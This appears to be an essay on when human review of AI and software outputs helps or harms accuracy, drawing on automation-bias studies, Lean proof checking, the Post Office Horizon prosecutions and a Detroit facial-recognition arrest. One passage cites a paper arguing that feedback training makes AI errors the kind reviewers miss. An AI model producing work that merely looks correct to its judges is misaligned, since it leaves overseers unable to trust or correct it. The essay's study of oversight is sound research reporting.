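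Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs (*f* = 0.02). The table shows what happens as the system improves while the reviewer stays the same.

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 outputs | Errors added per 1,000 outputs | Review helps if a system error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 18 | 0.36 times a false override |
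| 99% | 5 | 19.8 | 4 times a false override |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 20 | 40 times a false override |

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors (*d* = 0.5) but also changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones (*f* = 0.02). If the system is 90% accurate, the reviewer corrects 5% of all answers and makes 1.8% wrong, so review raises accuracy to 93.2%. If the system is 99% accurate, the reviewer corrects 0.5% and makes 1.98% wrong, so review lowers accuracy to about 97.5%. Review lowers accuracy once the system's own accuracy exceeds *d*/(*d* + *f*), or about 96%.

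The last column shows how the value of review depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, this reviewer should recheck women whom a 99.9% accurate tool has cleared. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the same review does harm. If a false override is three times as bad as a system error, for example because it delays urgent treatment, review does harm even at 90% accuracy. In every case, review also takes the reviewer's time.

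The inequality can also be written as *d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The left side measures how informative the reviewer's disagreement is, and the right side is the odds that the system is right. At 99% accuracy the odds are 99 to 1, so for review to help, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. A fully complacent reviewer, who approves everything, has *d* = *f* = 0 and neither helps nor harms the results directly, so complacency is dangerous mainly because other people believe the outputs are being checked.

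In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had replaced every rating they disagreed with, and had fixed every planted error they replaced, their review would have helped only while the system was less than about 81% accurate. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so their review would be more useful where big mistakes matter most.

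AI systems can also act as reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not measure how often the systems flagged correct claims as errors. If the best system reviewed a set of claims of which 99% were already correct, and people accepted all its corrections, it would improve accuracy only if it wrongly changed fewer than about 0.7% of the correct claims.

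The same arithmetic applies to the recruiters. Those with the 85% accurate AI were about 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI itself. They must have wrongly overridden at least one in eight of its correct recommendations even if they caught none of its errors, and about one in five if they caught half.

### The case for deference

Collins sees the recruiters' results as a reason to take people out of simple prediction tasks. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 74% when recruiters had the last word. Recruiters with the weaker AI were right about as often as that AI alone. Collins says the wider research on statistical prediction shows a similar pattern, in which people make better decisions with a good algorithm than without one, but still do worse than the algorithm alone.

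There is also evidence that people already defer too little. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people rely more on automation when it is more reliable, but not by as much as they should. The shortfall therefore grows as systems improve. This can be consistent with the evidence on complacency, since a radiologist may skim most of a tool's results and still overrule it too often on the few images that look odd.

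A hospital may defer to a system without believing it is infallible. It may know that the system will be wrong in 100 of 10,000 cases and still accept every result, because the reviewer described above would correct only 50 of those errors and add 198 new ones. After a patient comes to harm, an investigator can easily find the error that a reviewer might have caught, but not the 198 errors that review would have caused, because they never happened. Requiring more review after each accident could therefore more than double the number of mistakes.

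This argument is convincing when accuracy is well measured, the reviewer has no extra information and the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful. It doesn't apply to every weak system. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can make people perform worse than they would without it.

People can still improve on the results of a system that is more accurate on average, if they are better than it in some identifiable group of cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which researchers combined AI and human judgements according to confidence. The combination was right 90.3% of the time, more often than either the AI or the human raters alone.

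### Weak cases, shared errors and appeals

Suppose a system is right in 99% of cases overall, with 99.9% accuracy in ordinary cases and 82% accuracy in the 5% that are unusual. A reviewer who catches half of the system's errors (*d* = 0.5) and wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers (*f* = 0.02) would add about 15 errors per 1,000 cases by checking everything, compared with no review. Checking only the unusual cases would instead prevent nearly four errors per 1,000. The hospital can therefore defer to the system in ordinary cases and review the others, provided it can tell which are unusual.

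Sending people the cases where an AI model has low confidence doesn't guarantee that they will correct its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such test items, of which the model got only 46 right. Showing participants the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the model got right, but brought no clear gain on those it got wrong. When participants saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

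Deference also looks riskier when one fault affects thousands of decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose error rate halves while AI tools triple the number of applications. Each decision is more reliable, but harmful approvals rise by half. The errors may also be hard for people to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about AI systems that do safety research, argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges. The remaining errors would then tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

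Shared faults are also a good reason to check a random sample of outputs. If one fault affects 1% of outputs and a reviewer has a 50% chance of recognizing it each time, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of revealing it. Developers could then correct it in every future case. The inequality includes only the benefit of correcting one output at a time, so it understates the value of this kind of check. Reviewers can do it without the power to override outputs, which removes the risk of false overrides.

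The accuracy of people and AI systems can also change after an organisation has decided to defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the raters became better at fact-checking with practice, and their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. AI assistance then no longer helped them, and the versions that showed the model's judgement and confidence made them less accurate. A system can also get worse when it meets new kinds of cases, and an organisation that never checks won't know. To be 95% confident that a system is still at least 99% accurate, the organisation would need to verify about 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors.

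People affected by a decision often have information that both the system and the reviewer lack. Suppose a 99% accurate system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets ten wrong. Eight of the ten people wrongly treated appeal, and so do 40 of the other 990. The system was right in only 40 of the 48 appealed cases, or 83%. The reviewer who would have done harm by checking all 1,000 decisions now helps by checking only the appeals. People therefore need a way to contest the decisions of even a very accurate system.

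When someone doesn't answer a lawsuit, for example over a debt, an American court can enter a default judgment against them, and nobody raises problems with the case on their behalf. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps reviewers check whether such a case meets the legal requirements. Reviewers who used it were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without it. The AI helped people check a claim instead of giving them a decision to approve, which makes this an exception to Collins's pattern and at least a reason to keep a human reviewer.

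### Checking without trust in mathematics

Mathematicians can sometimes check AI output without trusting the system that produced it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

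About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Barring a bug, Lean rejects every proof with an invalid step and accepts every valid one written in its language. In the terms used above, *d* is close to 1 and *f* is close to 0, so a check helps however accurate the AI is, and nobody needs to estimate that accuracy before running one.

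AI has also made this kind of checking much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize a 166-page proof from OpenAI by hand. The estimate uses a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a research page is 20 times harder. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, formalizing the proof by hand would have taken more than 13,000 hours.

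People still have to check what the code proves. The Xena post gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be zero. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof. A true statement that differs from the one in the paper is harder to catch, because Lean will accept its proof.

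Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume that it covers the main result, and so treat the proof checker, rather than the AI, as infallible.

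Comparing a formal statement with the original can be a large job. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones carefully. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written Lean versions of research papers, warns that people must verify whether the formal statements match the originals. Even so, people have far less to check than a whole proof, and they know exactly which part to check.

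## What people do when the system is wrong

A doctor has to decide whether to accept an AI system's diagnosis, because no automatic check can prove it right. Researchers study such decisions by deliberately giving people wrong advice. People who think the system is infallible will follow the advice, but so may people who have no better answer, are short of time or fear blame for disagreeing with the system.

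### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe in writing online, because a language model trained mostly on text would probably invent them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong.

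The researchers ran five experiments, each comparing people who had AI advice with people who did not. In the first four, participants with AI chose whether to ask for its answer to each question. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically. In experiments 2 to 4, about half of the participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

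| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: confidence ratings added | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: payment reminders added | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
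| 3: payment reminders added | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI were right on 9.2% of questions on average, compared with 27.5% for those without it. The advice must have replaced about 18 right answers per 100 questions with wrong ones, rather than only filling gaps in people's knowledge. It also made people more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it.

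Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. The team also tried three leading models, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably have expected good advice.

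Following a doubtful answer can also be reasonable when wrong answers carry no penalty. In the unpaid groups, a person who had no idea lost nothing by typing the AI's answer, even if they thought it had only a one-in-five chance of being right. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimates they were right to answer, but their answers in experiment 2 cost them about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for paid participants without AI.

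Payment helped in part. With payment, people asked the AI about fewer of the six questions (4.9 instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3). Those with AI also gave more correct answers when paid, but some of the extra correct answers may have come from a web search, because the researchers did not record whether participants looked things up elsewhere. They had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this.

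The team did not ask participants what they thought of the AI, so it is unclear whether people trusted it, found it easier to commit when they had an answer to hand, or mistook fluent wording for knowledge. The average confidence of about 75 suggests that most participants were not certain, though some may have been.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical training gives doctors more knowledge to check a suggestion against than film fans have, but it does not fully protect them from wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12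 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Because these figures compare right advice with wrong advice, the gaps include any help the right suggestions gave. The system was also wrong unusually often after the first ten images. If radiologists grow warier as they see more errors, they might be even more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when errors are rare.

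*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each level of experience probably had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually unwilling to follow the AI could have made a large difference.

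Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

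Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received the errors were also less likely to make the correct diagnosis their first choice, by an adjusted 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, then on the other three the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and first-choice accuracy by about 37.

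Every physician in the trial by Qazi and colleagues could use ChatGPT, so it does not show whether bad advice was worse than none. The trial also included no untrained physicians, so the course may have helped, but not enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. Right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, though this figure probably refers to the odds.

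Some estimates of automation bias are much lower, partly because researchers count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and created one 38 times. The paper counts only the 38 new mistakes as automation bias, which gives a rate of about 7%.

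The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert and so could not have turned a correct estimate into a wrong one. If the AI had contradicted a correct first estimate only 100 times, for example, the experts would have abandoned that estimate in 38% of those cases. The 7% is useful for estimating how many patients an error would affect, but it is a poor measure of how well an expert will resist wrong advice.

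*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) mapped 140 studies published since 2015. Of these, 57 measured trust, and 10 of the 57 described overreliance, automation bias or confirmation bias, sometimes with clinicians accepting wrong recommendations. Those 10 are 18% of the studies that measured trust, which does not show what share of clinicians rely too much on AI. The other 47 studies may not have looked for overreliance. Only 17 of the 57 observed what people did, while 41 used self-reports of trust. Experiments in which the AI makes few mistakes also offer few opportunities to see whether people follow wrong advice.

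In the same review, 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI reported positive results. A tool can improve a doctor's work on average and still make it worse when the tool is wrong.

### Trust after a visible error

People may react differently once they see that a system has made a mistake. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, and judge its mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. But Rieger and colleagues found that their participants forgave machines at least as readily as a human colleague. Later experiments suggest that the reaction depends heavily on the kind of error people see.

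*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 364 people. Participants imagined themselves as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each watched a classifier label 14 images. In some groups it made no mistakes, and in the others it raised one false alarm at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. An earlier group of 117 people had rated how severe the false alarms were.

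Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. In the military setting, people who saw a severe mistake at the end rated their trust about 0.8 to 0.9 points lower than people who saw none, but those who saw a minor mistake at the end trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw no mistakes. On social media, trust was 0.28 or 0.55 points lower after a severe late mistake, depending on which of two error-free groups is used for comparison. Neither difference was statistically significant.

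If participants had trusted the classifier because they believed it never erred, even a minor mistake should have damaged their trust, since any mistake disproves infallibility. They seem to have cared more about the harm an error could do. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This reaction is sensible because a system capable of a disastrous error can be unfit for use even if it is usually right.

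The effect of timing is harder to justify. Thirteen right answers and one wrong one are the same evidence of accuracy in any order, unless a late error is a sign that the system is getting worse. People who saw an early mistake also had time to change their minds. One participant in the social media group called the classifier bad after its first answer and "surprisingly really good" by the end.

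A good reputation can soften the effect of an AI system's small errors, but apparently not of its large ones. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) reports on University at Buffalo research with more than 300 working adults. They read workplace scenarios that described an AI system either as highly competent or in neutral terms, then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Praise for the system raised trust and made people more forgiving of minor errors, but trust fell sharply after a major error, whatever the earlier description. The participants were reacting to imagined events, and employees who depend on a tool every day may find it harder to give up.

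How much people will pay to use a system gives a better idea of whether they would keep using it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

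If bidders cared only about average winnings, those bids imply that they expected success 54%, 48% and 42% of the time, after the tool had just succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Their expectations therefore fell by only 12 points as the tool's success rate fell by 40. They also bid cautiously after a single failure, perhaps because they disliked gambling or doubted that they could write a good prompt. These averages don't fit a belief that the tool is perfect or a sudden refusal to use it.

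The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off the tool more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The bids in the two cases differed by only about a cent, which could be chance. People may accept that a machine has different weaknesses from their own.

Across these experiments, people forgave errors that were minor or came early, and lost the most trust after a severe error that came late in a high-stakes setting. There is less evidence that they then stop using the system, because Freel and colleagues and the Buffalo team measured what people said, and the bids that Anthis and colleagues collected fell only gradually. However, Strong and colleagues mention clinical studies in which trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing within the expected range.

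### Other reasons to follow wrong advice

People with the same opinion of an AI can respond differently to its advice because their own skill differs. Suppose two radiologists each think that a tool is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. One radiologist is right 60% of the time and the other 95%. When the tool disagrees with the first, the chance that the tool is right is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%. When it disagrees with the second, the chance is only about 32%. Only the first should follow the tool, but a radiologist who thought it infallible would follow it at either skill level.

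This may be why experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in the mammogram and aneurysm studies. More justified confidence in themselves would be enough, even without a lower opinion of the AI. The difficulty of checking matters for a similar reason. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output becomes harder to confirm independently.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments that tested several explanations, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a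 short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents their work as evidence that AI has created a third mode of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation, but the results do not depend on that theory.

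The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to think of on their own. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong. The chatbot's errors lowered accuracy by about 14 points overall. If the errors affected only the people who consulted it, and those people were otherwise typical, accuracy among them fell by about 27 points. On that estimate, most of the people who gave the wrong answer after consulting the chatbot would have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

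#### Time pressure

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit. The time limit did more to impair people's own reasoning than to increase their reliance on the chatbot. In an analysis of all three experiments, time pressure cut the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected and corrected by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share they rejected but replaced with another wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%, and the share they accepted rose slightly.

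Studies of pathologists have similarly mixed results. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it. Average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the frequency of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting mistakes larger. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) notes that earlier research had found both more and less reliance when people were in a hurry. People who are rushed may accept the AI's advice without checking it, or they may ignore it.

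#### Payment and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed.

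Participants still followed the chatbot's wrong advice in 57.7% of cases. Anyone who did so learned immediately that the answer was wrong, so they could hardly go on thinking the chatbot was infallible. Some of these cases must have come before a participant had seen it fail. But if people kept following its advice afterwards, it was probably because they couldn't solve the puzzle or didn't want to make the effort.

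Higher stakes do not always make people better at using advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who risked losing pay took longer to decide but became worse at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In the film experiments, nearly all the advice was wrong, so anything that made people rely on it less was likely to help. When advice is often right, extra caution can also lead people to reject correct advice.

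#### Fear of blame

A doctor may follow advice they think is probably wrong if they expect more blame for overruling a correct system than for accepting an incorrect one. Suppose they expect three times as much blame for overruling correct advice. To minimise expected blame, they would follow the advice unless they thought the chance of it being wrong was above 75%. A doctor who put that chance at 70% would still follow the advice, even though they don't believe the system is infallible.

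Neither Marcoccia and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave varied who would be blamed. An older experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for accuracy. People who are accountable for accuracy have a reason to check the machine's output, but they also have a reason not to if they would be blamed for disagreeing with it.

### Experiments that measured trust as well as behaviour

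If most participants had thought the advice infallible, payment would not have made people ask the AI less often, experience would not have protected radiologists, and average confidence would have been close to 100. A minority could still have held the belief, but finding them would require measuring what each person thought about the AI as well as what they did.

Shaw and Nave gave participants a short questionnaire on their trust in AI and found that those who trusted it more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In the first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for someone one standard deviation above average in trust as for someone of average trust. For example, if a person of average trust followed wrong advice 80% of the time, the more trusting person would do so about 93% of the time.

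Reasoning ability mattered at least as much. Someone who scored one standard deviation above average on a short intelligence test had less than a quarter of an average scorer's odds of following wrong advice. In the same illustration, that would lower the 80% to about 48%. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so people who thought the chatbot had helped them may have reported more trust as a result. The questionnaire also measured only general trust.

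Other experiments show that trust and reliance do not always change together. Anthis and colleagues asked people before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be. Failures on easy diagrams lowered those expectations more than failures on hard ones did, even though the bids hardly differed. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured both trust and reliance. In that study, trust fell after the errors, but reliance fell less.

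People can also reject correct advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants did so when the AI was highly confident. The researchers asked participants whether they thought the average person, or they themselves, did better than the AI, and used the answers as control variables. Like the machine heuristic scale, these questions measure how participants think the AI compares with people, but not how often they expect it to be wrong.

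Anthis and colleagues' procedure could measure the belief more directly. Before each of the ten demonstrations, participants predicted whether the tool would succeed and earned 10 cents if they were right. Someone who thought the tool infallible would predict success every time until the first failure, but so would many others, because predicting success is the best bet for anyone who thinks the tool is right more than half the time. To tell these groups apart, researchers could offer a small sure payment for predicting success and a large prize for correctly predicting a failure. Someone who expects one failure in 20 would bet on failure at odds of 50 to 1, but someone certain that the tool cannot fail would refuse at any odds.

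## Oversight and blame when the system is presumed right

Participants in an experiment who wrongly accept a machine's answer lose a few cents at most, but in courts, police stations and hospitals, someone else often bears the loss. Rules or habits in these places determine who must prove what when someone disputes the output. If that person has to prove the machine wrong, the result can be much the same as if everyone involved believed it infallible. The best-documented example is the British Post Office scandal.

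### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI, and programmers had written every step it followed. It came from ICL, a British computer company owned by Fujitsu, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. Sub-postmasters, self-employed people who often had a shop on the same premises, ran most of the branches. They entered each sale and payment in Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have.

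When a branch held less than Horizon recorded, the Post Office treated the gap as a real loss and usually told the sub-postmaster to pay it. Sub-postmasters could not see enough of the system's data to trace a discrepancy. Many called the helpline, and some later testified that its staff had told them nobody else was having such problems. To keep trading, some signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash in the branch, so a software error could lead to a charge of false accounting.

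The Post Office, the alleged victim of the shortfalls, investigated them itself and prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015. It also controlled access to the records.

Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2010 the Post Office prosecuted her for stealing about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and her lawyers argued that Horizon might have produced the shortfall. They asked for more data about the system. When they did not get enough, they asked the judge to halt the case, but the judge refused. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution about how Horizon worked. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

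The correction took most of another decade. Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led 555 claimants in suing the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He said that insisting Horizon was robust, as the Post Office had, was like maintaining that the earth is flat. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

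Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The organisation nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". On that finding, the prosecutions required only that the Post Office act as if Horizon never erred and that courts not make it prove this, even if not everyone in the organisation believed it.

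### The presumption that a computer was working

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required prosecutors in England, and anyone else who relied on a computer record, to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault could not have affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that the section did not address the most common source of error, mistakes in the data people typed in, and that complex systems had become hard to certify. The first argument was close to David Ahl's view in 1975 that people make mistakes and computers hardly ever do. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

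Courts then fell back on an older common law rule, which Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, describes as a rebuttable presumption that computers producing evidence were operating correctly at the material time. A defendant can overturn this presumption, but must first point to some evidence of a fault. The prosecution then has to prove that the computer was working. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs, so the defendants had the least access to such evidence.

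A court that presumes the system is right can often be wrong even if the system rarely errs, because courts see only the cases that end in an accusation. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month and the software creates a false shortfall in one branch out of 1,000, so that it is right 99.9% of the time. If thieves take money from 20 branches that month, investigators will find about 30 shortfalls, ten of them false. A court that presumes every shortfall is real will wrongly blame about a third of the people accused.

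It is hard to say how much the legal presumption that computers work correctly contributed to the convictions. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, often in the hope of avoiding prison, so no jury tested the records. In Misra's trial, the prosecution did call a witness about Horizon. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the Post Office had failed in its duty to investigate and disclose problems with the system, a duty it had regardless of the presumption.

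Section 69 might not have protected the defendants either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, without requiring a computer expert. The presumption made it easier for the Post Office not to look for faults, but a prosecutor determined to defend Horizon could probably have met the older rule by having someone at the Post Office vouch for the system.

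In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which ran until April. According to SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025), Horizon starkly exposed the presumption's limits. Reform is difficult, though. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports that prosecutors use computer evidence in everything from complex fraud to high-volume cases such as driving offences, and that the ministry wanted a rule that would also work for the growing use of AI. The courts could not cope if every speeding case needed an expert on the camera's software.

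In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome, and the government that issued it had left office. The presumption seems to remain in force almost seven years after Fraser's judgment.

A presumption that the computer was working properly proves even less for AI than it did for Horizon. If a program wrongly links a suspect's voice to a recording because the two voices are unusually alike, it has made what Turing called an error of conclusion, and the defence could search the software for a fault and find none. The court would learn more by asking how often the program is wrong about similar recordings.

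### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Police can presume that a machine is right even when its operators tell them not to. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. According to Kashmir Hill's 2020 article in *The New York Times*, the state police warned in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

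Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still from the video beside his face. He recalled one detective saying that the computer must have got it wrong.

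Prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit, and the police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or a line-up that followed directly from one.

The line-up relied on the same video as the software's search, so it was not independent confirmation, though it probably looked that way to the detectives. The software had searched millions of photographs for faces that resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared its result with that video was likely to see a resemblance, whether or not it was the same man. The detectives could have counted the same evidence twice in this way without believing that the software was infallible.

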